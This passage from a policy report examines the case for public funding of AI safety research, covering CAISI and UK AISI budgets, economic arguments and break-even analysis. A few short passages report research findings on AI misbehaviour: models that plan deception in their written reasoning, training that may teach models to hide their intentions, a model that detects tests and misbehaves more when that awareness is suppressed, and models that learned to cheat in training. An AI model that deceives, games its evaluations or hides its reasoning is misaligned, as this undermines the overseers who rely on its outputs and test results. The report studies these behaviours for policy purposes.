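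UK AISI also has supporters close to the prime minister. Transformer reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its staff work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister also has an AI taskforce. When ministers looked for a response to the incidents, they were already taking advice from Leung, who knew what the institute could do with more money. CAISI's informal link to the White House is much newer and has not yet brought it any money.

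Political support for safety research seems to matter more than the form of government. Canada and India also have parliamentary systems in which the cabinet largely controls spending, yet they gave safety a tiny part of their AI budgets. Since Bletchley, British prime ministers have treated AI testing as a source of international influence, which may be easier in a country with few leading AI companies of its own to worry about. A handful of countries is too few to settle the matter, and British support could disappear. The government cut UK AISI's planned budget from £66 million to £60 million with little public argument, and a future Chancellor who lost interest could cut it again as quickly as Healey raised it.

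## Why should taxpayers pay for safety research?

The main reason for taxpayers to fund AI safety research is that companies gain too little from some of it to pay for it themselves. A company that makes a discovery gets only part of the benefit, and many of the people its AI systems could harm are not its customers. Governments also need test results from people who don't work for the developer. The case is much weaker for research that makes AI products more reliable, because companies have good reason to fund research that helps them sell more. Most of the evidence for and against public funding comes from economic theory, counts of published papers and other fields of research.

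### Research that helps rivals and strangers

Suppose a method for detecting deceptive AI models would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single developer would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. Economists call the benefit to the other four a spillover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers probably lead companies to do too little exploratory safety research. The results of this research are mostly ideas and algorithms, which rivals can use too, and researchers have to spend much of the money upfront.

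A separate problem is that developers may lose nothing when their AI systems harm outsiders, such as when someone uses one to make fake sexual images of a real person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar example and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, which lose money or reputation when their chatbots give customers bad legal advice. If the supplier trains the model to make fewer mistakes, every agency gains. But the supplier earns only as much of that gain as it can negotiate in fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies tend to spend more on safety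 than would maximise the industry's profits, because they compete with each other. A market can therefore produce plenty of safety work when the businesses that buy a model lose money or reputation from its mistakes. The analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build AI that outperforms human scientists. In the model, a disaster at any one company ruins all three, and each company counts only its own loss, not the public's.

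Gan's results challenge the case for research funding. Requiring all three companies to raise the share of their computing used for safety from 5% to 25% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A rule that slows all three companies without raising that share reduces the probability to 4%. These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan assumes that five times as much computing makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast.

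In the model, slowing down helps only because the companies keep learning about safety in the meantime. Without that learning, a slower pace would just prolong the danger. Someone who accepts the model might prefer to spend public money on enforcing a speed limit, which would still depend on that learning to be useful.

There is little direct evidence that AI companies underinvest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that nobody had studied safety investment in the AI market directly, and relied on theory and studies of other industries. The best substitute is a count of what companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these papers, 39% were about better ways of training models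 on human feedback, and 24% were about interpretability.

Delaney and colleagues also considered which subjects would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected companies to keep neglecting three subjects, which together accounted for only three of the 80 papers:

- systems that are safe by design, for example because of mathematical proofs
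- interactions between several AI systems
- small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, so that they can test safety methods on them

Companies have since done more on at least one of these. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes 2025 research in which Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat in training and then became more deceptive in other tasks. OpenAI also has an obvious reason to study how its agents interact, now that they have attacked another company. Safety by design is still a good candidate for public money, and Britain's ARIA set out to fund it through Safeguarded AI. Companies may also be neglecting less than a count of papers suggests, because the count misses research they don't publish.

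### Who judges the products

A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result, because a bad one can delay a launch or help someone who is suing the company. CNAS points out that outsiders also struggle to tell whether a developer is doing enough about safety.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that commercial interests affect which subjects companies study. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and by the end of the period only university researchers were paying attention to bias. About 4% of company papers covered high-stakes subjects such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion.

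But the universities managed only 6%, so freedom from commercial pressure was clearly not enough to get these subjects studied. Strauss and colleagues blame part of the gap on the fact that companies hold the records of how people use their products and outsiders can rarely see them. A law that gave researchers access to these records might do more for this kind of research than another grant programme.

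The evidence for independent testing of models is better, since UK AISI found vulnerabilities in models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested.

Government testers have interests of their own, though. The Trump administration wants American AI to succeed, and it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Private testers are an alternative, but if the developer chooses and pays them, they have a reason to please it. CNAS recommends that national security agencies support several independent evaluators, because each will miss problems that others catch. The government can pay for independent testing without having its own employees do all of it.

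### What governments need to know

Governments regulate AI, buy it and have to respond when it goes wrong. They can't do any of this well if they depend on the companies that build it to explain how it works.

Recent research shows how an inexpert government buyer could go wrong. Some models reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to deceive the user. If the buyer refused any model that revealed such plans, which might seem sensible, developers could respond by training their models to suppress this reasoning. CNAS warns that such training may only teach a model to hide its intentions, so the refusal could make models more dangerous.

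Test results can mislead buyers too. On some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. An agency that didn't know this would trust a good score too much.

Armed forces also have needs that the commercial market is unlikely to meet. Developers try to make their models honest and harmless, while a military system may have to withhold information from users without clearance, deceive an enemy or help direct the use of force. It must do these things only when authorised.

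These are strong reasons for a government to employ experts, but weaker ones for funding university research. An agency can learn a lot by reading what others publish. Money also doesn't guarantee expertise, as NIST's unfilled AI positions show. CNAS suggests giving company experts security clearance in advance and bringing them in during a crisis. That would be quick and cheap, but if the crisis involved their employer's model, the government would be relying on the people it most needed to check. University grants help by training researchers who don't yet work for anyone.

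### Would safer AI spread faster?

Some supporters argue that safety research pays for itself because people will use AI more once they can rely on it. The Federation of American Scientists makes this argument in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, citing a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. CNAS similarly expects a lack of trust to replace AI's limited abilities as the main barrier to its use in national security.

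The poll shows that trust is low, but it doesn't show that low trust keeps people from using AI. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still use it every day. Large buyers don't always wait until they trust AI either. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

A more serious problem is that if customers will pay for reliability, companies don't need taxpayers to fund it. The Federation of American Scientists itself expects companies to fix failures that hurt their business, such as chatbots that give bad customer service and self-driving cars that crash. The federation wants public money for problems with little immediate commercial return, such as explaining why large models develop unexpected abilities.

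The adoption argument is stronger for common tests and standards. A buyer can't easily tell a reliable model from one that only appears reliable, so a company that invests in reliability may get no reward for it. A trusted public test would let buyers compare products. CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025) argues that this work suits the federal government because it takes years, may never make money, and requires neutrality and access to classified information.

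### The companies have the money and the models

US companies invested about $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to the same CNAS submission. That is about 33 times what civilian agencies had for AI research in FY2025. In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the federal government allocated to academic AI research outside defence, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024, industry was producing 90% of notable AI models.

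The companies also do influential safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that other researchers cite safety work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than work from any university in their sample. A critic could reasonably ask what another $10 million of public money would add.

Public funding could add a lot if it pays for research that companies don't fund. A company with a large budget may still spend little on research that won't lead to a product, and CNAS thinks developers struggle to justify moving scarce staff and computing power away from immediate competition. Some subjects also don't require the largest models, which is why Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability well suited to universities.

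When researchers need the latest models, governments can ask companies to share them. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a consortium in which the government would pay for staff, companies would provide models and computing, and universities would do the research. In return, companies would get early access to the results and could use them commercially. DARPA's AI Forge has a similar structure. But a company that provides a model can also withdraw it, so public researchers would be unwise to depend on a single supplier.

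### Does public money replace private money?

If a company was going to pay for a project anyway, a public grant for the same work may only save the company money. Economists call this crowding out. They have studied it for decades in other fields, and most recent studies find little of it.

Early studies had mixed results on whether public R&D funding increases or replaces private R&D. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, a review of 35 years of research, found the evidence "ambivalent" and criticised the studies' design. A later review, *Public R&D policies and private R&D investment*, found that newer studies typically show that subsidies increase private research.

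*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that 10% more government funding led, on average, to 5% to 6% more private funding. The study used data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Simply comparing government and private funding can mislead, because governments may fund industries in which companies were already planning to spend more. To avoid this problem, the study used predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects.

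The dollar value of that effect depends on how much companies already spend. If the government and companies each spend $100 million, an extra $10 million of public money brings in $5 million to $6 million of private money. In AI, private investment is about 33 times civilian federal research, so the same percentages would mean that each public dollar attracts more than $16, which is implausible. The study is good evidence against crowding out in general, but its percentages don't apply to AI safety.

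Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, reached a more modest conclusion from 52 studies published since 2000. After correcting for journals' preference for certain kinds of results, they rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private spending, but they found no evidence that subsidies add much to it. On this evidence, a $1 million subsidy leads to roughly $1 million of extra research.

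Most of these studies cover subsidies to companies, but most public money for AI safety goes to universities and government laboratories. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank on technology policy, reports that each dollar for university or government laboratory research typically leads to another $0.10 to $0.30 of research spending, and that the figure for NIH-funded medical research is $0.32. ITIF was trying to refute the claim that public funding crowds out private research, so it may have chosen favourable studies. But another survey, *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D*, also concludes that research by public bodies stimulates private research.

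AI safety could still be an exception. It has few experienced researchers, so a public programme may hire people who would otherwise do similar work at a company. In Tsoy's model, displacement could even be complete. When the supplier does more safety training, each customer cuts its own by just enough to leave the total unchanged. The total rises only after customers have stopped paying for their own training, so a small subsidy to the supplier before then would not raise it.

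Agencies can reduce the risk of displacing company research by funding work that companies show no sign of doing, as UK AISI tried to do with its Challenge Fund. Some displacement would also be acceptable if it moved research into the open. A university team would normally publish an interpretability method that a company could keep to itself.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Delaney and colleagues note that one of the most successful safety methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also made AI systems more useful. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety. Taxpayers who fund similar work could speed up the technology they are worried about, and could be paying for work that companies would gladly pay for themselves.

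Cheaper computing for developers has the same problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses an economic model to show that cheaper computing increases safety only under some conditions, such as when safety improves faster than performance as computing grows. Otherwise, developers may use it mainly to compete harder.

Funders can avoid some of this by excluding work that mainly improves performance, as NSF did in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Research on restricting what an untrusted agent can do is also less likely to make the agent smarter. No rule will prevent this entirely, since developers can use even a good test to find where their model needs improvement.

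Any public contribution to capabilities would probably be small, since the middle estimate of $81 million for safety research at US civilian agencies is less than a thousandth of private AI investment. Publicly funded results that everyone can read also give no single developer a lead. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings at once, the race would slow down because nobody could get ahead, though real companies don't do this.

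### Bad choices and political favourites

Officials may fund weak projects, or fund good ones for the wrong reasons. In 2026, two weeks after White House science adviser Michael Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee, the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren published a letter accusing his office of interfering at NSF. According to the letter, the White House was influencing which calls for proposals NSF published, and possibly some individual grants, and NSF was 30% to 40% behind the previous year in paying out money. The accusations come from the opposing party and are partly based on unnamed sources, but they fit the stalled grants and the proposal to give political appointees more power over awards.

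Political interference is a good reason to divide the money among several agencies and use outside reviewers, but not to leave all safety research to companies. Company managers can cancel a project faster than a government can, and they don't have to explain why.

There is also some evidence that agency staff can choose projects well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 10% of projects funded by SGER, an earlier programme of small, fast grants, led to transformative results. "Transformative" is a matter of judgement, and the figure would mean more with a comparison group, but it suggests that officials don't always pick the safest proposal.

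### Making the companies pay

Governments could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, or require them to meet safety standards. Tsoy compares these options with subsidies. Audits and fines increase safety investment without a research budget, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Very strict rules may drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but they have to be funded. Tsoy assumes that the government enforces its rules perfectly, which makes regulation look better than it would be in practice.

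Liability works best when a victim can prove who caused the harm. That may be impossible if several companies' agents cause an accident together, or if the damage appears years later. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

Regulation avoids some of these problems, but it needs research too. A rule that models must be safe is hard to enforce without a reliable way to test them. This is why the European Commission is paying for such tests.

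A levy on developers would fund shared research. A charge of 0.1% on $109.1 billion of investment would raise about $109 million a year, more than the middle estimate for all civilian safety research. No developer could leave the cost to its rivals, and the companies that create the risk would pay instead of taxpayers. In Tsoy's model, a tax on the companies that benefit from a supplier's safety work can cover part of a subsidy for that work. US drug companies already pay fees that fund part of the government's review of their products.

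A levy on AI developers would need an act of Congress, and unless that law reserved the money for research, Congress could spend it on something else. Developers would probably want a say in how the government used it. Some might also cut their own safety budgets by the amount of the levy, so that it replaced private spending instead of adding to it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could achieve something similar. If AI companies had to insure themselves through a mutual (a customer-owned insurer), they would all have to contribute to an organisation that saves money when accidents become rarer and so has a reason to fund safety research. But the mutual would mostly care about accidents that lead to claims, so it would have little reason to study harm for which no court would hold a company liable.

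### Private donors and the NIST letter

Philanthropists can share the cost, as Open Philanthropy did with NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. They can decide quickly and support ideas that an agency would struggle to defend in Congress. But they may influence what the government studies, and NIST faced that suspicion within weeks of announcing the institute that became CAISI.

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats from the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about its plans to fund outside safety research. In the letter, quoted at length in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to award money openly, hold safety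 researchers to the same standards as other scientists and brief the committee on its plans. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they were mainly concerned about money going to organisations whose research might not be transparent.

The worry about private donors comes from a news story, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, not from the quoted passages. A committee spokeswoman said that on 2 November NIST staff had described plans to fund two outside groups without apparent competition. Two anonymous sources said one was RAND, a large research organisation whose senior staff had helped write President Biden's executive order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Of this, $10.5 million appears to be a gift for RAND's president to spend at his discretion, which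 Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates to October 2023, the month of the order.

Critics feared that a donor could pay an organisation to help shape a policy that would then send public money to the same organisation. Nothing in the story shows that Open Philanthropy chose NIST's research or that RAND's work was poor. NIST said it had not decided anything and was exploring a competitive process. But the committee was right to ask for an open competition, because without one outsiders couldn't have checked whether RAND was the best choice.

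Ten weeks after the letter, three of its six signatories asked appropriators for an additional $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024), so the letter did not reject public funding.

Donors also pay for some of the advocacy. CNAS's *Off Target*, which calls for more federal alignment research, had support from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control.

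An agency could limit a donor's influence over what gets studied by choosing and publishing its research priorities first, then accepting private money only for subjects on that list. Barring the donor's employees from the grants, as NSF did, doesn't limit that influence.

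## How much public funding would be enough?

A reasonable target for the next few years might be about $230 million a year across US civilian agencies, nearly three times the middle estimate of what they spend on AI safety research now. Of that, $84 million would go to CAISI, the amount the think tank IFP estimates the centre's assigned tasks would cost. Nobody can calculate the right total, because nobody knows how much a given budget would reduce the risk of harm. But an increase of this size is easy to justify if AI could plausibly cause a very expensive disaster, while the case for spending billions depends much more on guesswork.

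### What would have to be true for the money to pay off

Break-even analysis estimates how much good a programme would have to do to justify its cost. In March 2026, RAND used it to examine whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research could pay off under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. A RAND report from October 2025 examined what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their cost, including measures that limit the damage after something goes wrong.

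The method suits AI because people who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still agree on a budget. Someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts it at 2% might both believe that a good research programme could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

In the simplest case, there is one possible disaster, which would cost *L*. Its probability is *p₀* without the programme and *p₁* with it, so the programme reduces the expected loss from *p₀L* to *p₁L*. If the programme costs *C*, it is worth funding when

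(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* ≥ *C*

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The programme breaks even if it reduces the disaster's probability by one percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%. The table shows how the required reduction changes with the programme's cost and the size of the loss.

| Cost of the programme | Loss of $13 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
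|---|---|---|---|
| $84 million | 0.65 points | 0.008 points | 0.0008 points |
| $1.5 billion | 12 points | 0.15 points | 0.015 points |
| $10 billion | 77 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |

The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost roughly $13 billion worldwide, according to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). A faulty security update crashed Windows computers, and technicians had to repair them by hand. AI did not cause the outage, but AI agents with access to important systems could do similar damage. An $84 million programme might be a good way to prevent one such outage, but a $10 billion one would not.

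There may be many such incidents, though. Jackson, a RAND researcher, draws on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that failures in complex and tightly connected systems combine in ways no designer can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable. Jackson expects AI agents to make these accidents more common. The programme is worth its cost if the incidents it prevents would have cost at least *C* in total. The CrowdStrike outage cost US firms more than $5 billion, so a $10 billion programme would pay for itself by preventing two outages of that size. If the government also counted losses abroad, preventing one would be enough.

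Perrow's idea also weakens the case for research. If some accidents will happen whatever researchers discover, the government might save more by helping hospitals and power companies recover quickly. Jackson argues for more resilience, not specifically for a larger research budget.

### Where a one-point reduction could come from

The reduction in probability is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on several other numbers, and there is little evidence for any of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the programme has a 20% chance of producing a method that works, and the method would halve the risk if every developer used it. The expected reduction is 10% × 20% × 50%, or one percentage point. If developers responsible for only half of the risk adopt the method, the reduction is half a point, and the $10 billion programme no longer breaks even.

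Only the risk reduction caused by the public money counts. If companies would have developed the same method a year later, the programme gets credit for one year of lower risk. Future losses also have to be discounted. At 3% a year, a trillion-dollar loss 20 years from now is equivalent to about $550 billion today, so the required reduction rises from one point to 1.8.

Other benefits make the threshold easier to reach. If better tests produce $4 billion in benefits by letting hospitals and banks adopt useful AI sooner, the $10 billion programme needs to prevent only $6 billion of expected losses. Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar idea to the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours measures that are cheap or clearly beneficial even if those risks turn out to be unlikely. This is a sensible rule for a first budget increase,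 but it can exclude research whose only benefit is preventing a rare disaster.

Break-even analysis also can't show how much funding is enough, because a programme can break even overall while most of its budget prevents less harm than it costs. Suppose the first $100 million reduces the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.5 percentage points, and the remaining $9.9 billion reduces it by another 0.6 percentage points. The whole programme prevents $11 billion of expected losses for $10 billion, so it more than breaks even, but the last $9.9 billion prevents only $6 billion of those losses. A government should keep adding money only while each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of expected harm, and it can't tell when to stop without knowing how quickly the returns diminish.

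### When the possible loss includes everyone's lives

If AI could kill most people, a very large budget would be justified. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* explains economist Chad Jones's reasoning with the example of airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car and make death in a crash less likely. Jones applies the same trade-off between money and risk to AI. In some of his scenarios, the justified spending exceeds 20% of GDP, according to Quality Digest, and he thinks even a 1% risk is a reason to act. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, but he wrote his papers on this subject before the move.

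For the United States, 20% of GDP is more than $6 trillion a year, tens of thousands of times what civilian agencies spend on AI safety research. A simple calculation shows why such figures are so large. US agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an $84 million programme would break even if it reduced the chance of them all dying by one in 40 million.

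This is a strong argument against spending almost nothing, but it doesn't help much in choosing a budget, because nearly any programme would seem worth funding. A $10 billion programme would need to reduce the risk by only three in a million to justify its cost. No evidence could show whether it had done that or had accidentally increased the risk by the same amount, for example by making AI more capable.

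Jones's figures also measure how much people should be willing to give up for a lower risk, not how much researchers could usefully spend. A country could make much of that sacrifice in other ways, such as by limiting the pace of AI development and accepting slower economic growth.

### What CAISI's tasks would cost

IFP estimates how many people each of CAISI's assigned tasks would need, then adds the other costs, which doesn't require estimating the probability of disaster. To check its numbers, it spoke to people at leading testing organisations and compared staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI.

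IFP prices two versions of the centre. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests of new models, write baseline standards and meet outside groups twice a year. It could not work with DARPA on research or do much to help industry respond to AI incidents. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million and could do everything on the list.

IFP gives costs for the four groups of tasks and percentages for most other items. The last four rows of the table follow from those percentages, assuming the task costs are all for staff.

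| Annual cost of an equipped CAISI | $m |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Leadership, operations and other support staff | about 12.7 |
| Other overheads, at 10% of staff costs | about 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants, at 10% of staff costs and overheads | about 7.1 |
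| Computing, at 8% of staff costs and overheads | about 5.7 |
| Total | 84.0 |

Most of the money would pay for staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's running costs. This comes to about $350,000 per person, so the equipped centre would have roughly 185 people and the limited one nearly 60.

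Much of the work is slow and needs experts. A model's score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so testers have to try different set-ups to find out what the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning, because it may fail a question that was badly written or pass one by trying every possible answer.

The estimate may be slightly too high. IFP says it assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, but its total allows for about one in four. With the stated ratios, the total would be $74 million to $79 million. The multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's running costs, so adding another 10% for overheads may count some of them twice.

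But two other assumptions may make the estimate too low. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic when models improve quickly and can sometimes tell they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 can. The share of the budget for computing is also small for a centre meant to test every important model repeatedly. If computing came to 25% of staff costs and overheads instead of 8%, the total would rise to about $96 million.

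These errors partly cancel out, so $84 million is a reasonable estimate for this list of tasks. IFP describes it as the minimum in its summary but as the maximum in its appendix ("up to $84M"). The estimate is close to the $100 million a year that Representative Jay Obernolte wanted and far above the $20 million in H.R. 9363. The president's FY2027 request of $27 million would pay for roughly the limited version.

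A list of assigned tasks doesn't show whether they are worth doing. Congress could give CAISI less money if it decided that the intelligence agencies should compare Chinese and American models, or more money if it asked for more research on AI control.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its testing centre if it matched the share of government spending that Britain devotes to UK AISI. This comparison is much less useful than the task list, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. UK AISI's budget of about $81 million is a better comparison, and it is almost the same as IFP's estimate from the task list.

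### $1.5 billion for AI that can run a power plant

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes a much larger research programme. Federal agencies would coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years, or $300 million a year, in AI for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, whose failure could hurt people or damage the environment. The existing White House bodies for AI and computing research would coordinate the spending, and CAISI would help set a research agenda for measuring progress.

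Carchidi argues that today's models improve on tests without becoming dependable. A safety-critical system has to be accurate, and it has to give the same output each time it receives the same input. Large language models can fail at both. He cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who points out that the military spent 30 years developing drones, while generative AI went almost directly from academic research to mass use. It skipped the stage in which engineers test a technology under increasingly realistic conditions.

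Carchidi's preferred solution is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules and logic. DARPA's CLARA programme and the Rutgers-led project use similar ideas. He also wants NSF to set up an institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI and fund it with $80 million to $100 million over five years. That is at least four times what the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society won in 2023.

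Carchidi describes a real problem, but committing $1.5 billion to one approach is risky, especially one that, like CLARA, would probably do little for the safety of today's general-purpose models. The Rutgers-led project costs $1.5 million a year, so $300 million a year could fund 200 projects of that size, but there are probably not 200 strong teams ready to start. A smaller programme that also funded competing approaches would let the government compare results before spending the rest.

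The proposals differ so much in size because they would pay for different things. IFP's budget would fund a government office that tests models other people have built. Carchidi's programme would try to develop a more dependable kind of AI. Jones's figures don't describe a programme. Averaging the amounts would therefore be meaningless, and comparing totals is misleading without checking how many years they cover. $1.5 billion is about 18 times $84 million, but it is less than four times as much per year.

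### Hiring is slower than appropriating

At IFP's cost per person, CAISI's $15 million budget for FY2026 could support about 33 people. CAISI would need about 150 more to reach 185. NIST planned to add 34 positions with the increase requested for FY2027, and at that rate adding 150 would take more than four years. NIST already had unfilled AI positions in FY2025.

IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders will need to be paid more than the standard limit, which NIST can exceed under special hiring rules. Doubling the full cost of 30 senior experts, from $350,000 to $700,000 each, would add about $10.5 million a year, which a budget of $84 million could cover. Permission to spend that money on higher salaries could help CAISI more than using it for extra positions at ordinary pay.

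CAISI could also borrow experts from universities or other agencies, and other agencies could pay it to run tests for them. IFP considers these useful stopgaps but not enough for even the limited version. The proposed EPIC Act would create a non-profit NIST Foundation, which could use money from companies and philanthropists for fellowships and partnerships. But if AI companies paid for the fellowships of people who test their models, that would create the conflict of interest that independent testing is supposed to avoid.

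The supply of researchers outside government is harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that more than 3,700 people applied to a policy fellowship programme. That shows a lot of interest in AI policy, but an applicant who can write a good policy proposal may not be able to find a backdoor in a model.

Grant programmes provide better evidence. Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's AI Forge, and NSF's director said in 2021 that the agency could fund only half of the proposals that reviewers thought worth funding. If that is also true of AI safety, NSF could double its grants for robustness and interpretability without lowering its standards much. To expand further, the field would need more senior researchers to supervise projects and review proposals, and training them takes years. A large increase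 followed by a large cut would be especially wasteful, because universities would train students for jobs that then disappeared.

### Access that money can't buy

However large its budget is, CAISI can't buy an unreleased AI model unless the developer agrees. The road safety agency doesn't have this problem with cars. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the agency crashes cars with dummies inside and shares the results with the public. If a manufacturer refused to cooperate, the agency could buy the car from a dealer.

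Claude Mythos Preview shows how little a large budget can help an agency get access to a model. CISA has about $2.6 billion for FY2026 and is responsible for helping defend critical infrastructure from the kind of attack the model could carry out. Yet according to IFP, it still didn't have the model weeks after its release.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way to assess models with advanced hacking abilities before release, but left participation voluntary. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency will develop the tests, and that the NSA's director will decide which models count as advanced. The tests will be classified, so university researchers won't be able to learn from them, just as they can't learn from CAISI's unpublished reports.

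A law requiring developers to give government testers access would cost taxpayers little and could make CAISI's budget more useful. Without such a law, some of the 150 extra staff might spend their time testing models that are already public.

Computing power is easier to buy, and an agency can add more within months. But none of the budgets proposed for CAISI would let it train its own leading model, so researchers will continue to depend on models that companies share or publish.

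### What an extra dollar would buy

Even a small public grant can fund several kinds of work. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) describes a three-year NSF grant of $896,000 to a team led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois. The team will try out standard records of where scientific models and datasets came from, create a new engineering role to check AI projects before they run at a supercomputing centre, and teach students to spot poisoned data. This costs about $300,000 a year, less than IFP's estimate of what a single federal employee costs. The project is mostly AI security research, and nobody yet knows how well it will work.

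| Annual spending | What more money would mainly buy | What would probably run short first |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000, for one university project | Another team working on a neglected problem | Grant money |
| $10 million to $27 million, for CAISI | Basic tests of more models | Qualified staff |
| $27 million to $84 million, for CAISI | More frequent tests, standards and work with industry | Staff and access to unreleased models |
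| $300 million, for Carchidi's programme | Hundreds of projects on dependable AI | Experienced research teams |
| $1 billion, for an illustrative $10 billion over ten years | New laboratories, large computing facilities and many more trainees | Good projects and people able to judge them |

CAISI's first funding increase would probably achieve the most per dollar, since the centre has too few people to cover even its main tasks. Later increases would pay for work that matters less or that others can do. IFP would assign few staff to general tests of what models can do, because companies already run these well. It believes that many more people could work on tests for backdoors and for resistance to attack before returns diminish, but that much of this research can happen outside government. Once CAISI has its core team, an extra dollar for these subjects may therefore be better spent on a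 university grant.

These limits are a reason to increase CAISI's funding gradually. Doubling the centre's appropriation every year would raise it from $10 million to $80 million in three years. Congress could stop the increases if CAISI left much of the money unspent or if developers refused to cooperate. NSF already has more good proposals than it can fund, so it could increase its grants sooner if it had enough staff to award them.

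The $230 million target combines $84 million for CAISI with about $142 million for NSF grants on robustness and interpretability, twice what NSF is estimated to spend on them now. The total would be nearly 7% of civilian AI research funding in FY2025. It would cost $145 million a year more than the middle estimate of current spending, or $725 million more over five years. To break even, the extra spending would have to reduce the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate of NSF's current spending could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the same reasoning could support a target anywhere from $150 million to $400 million a year.
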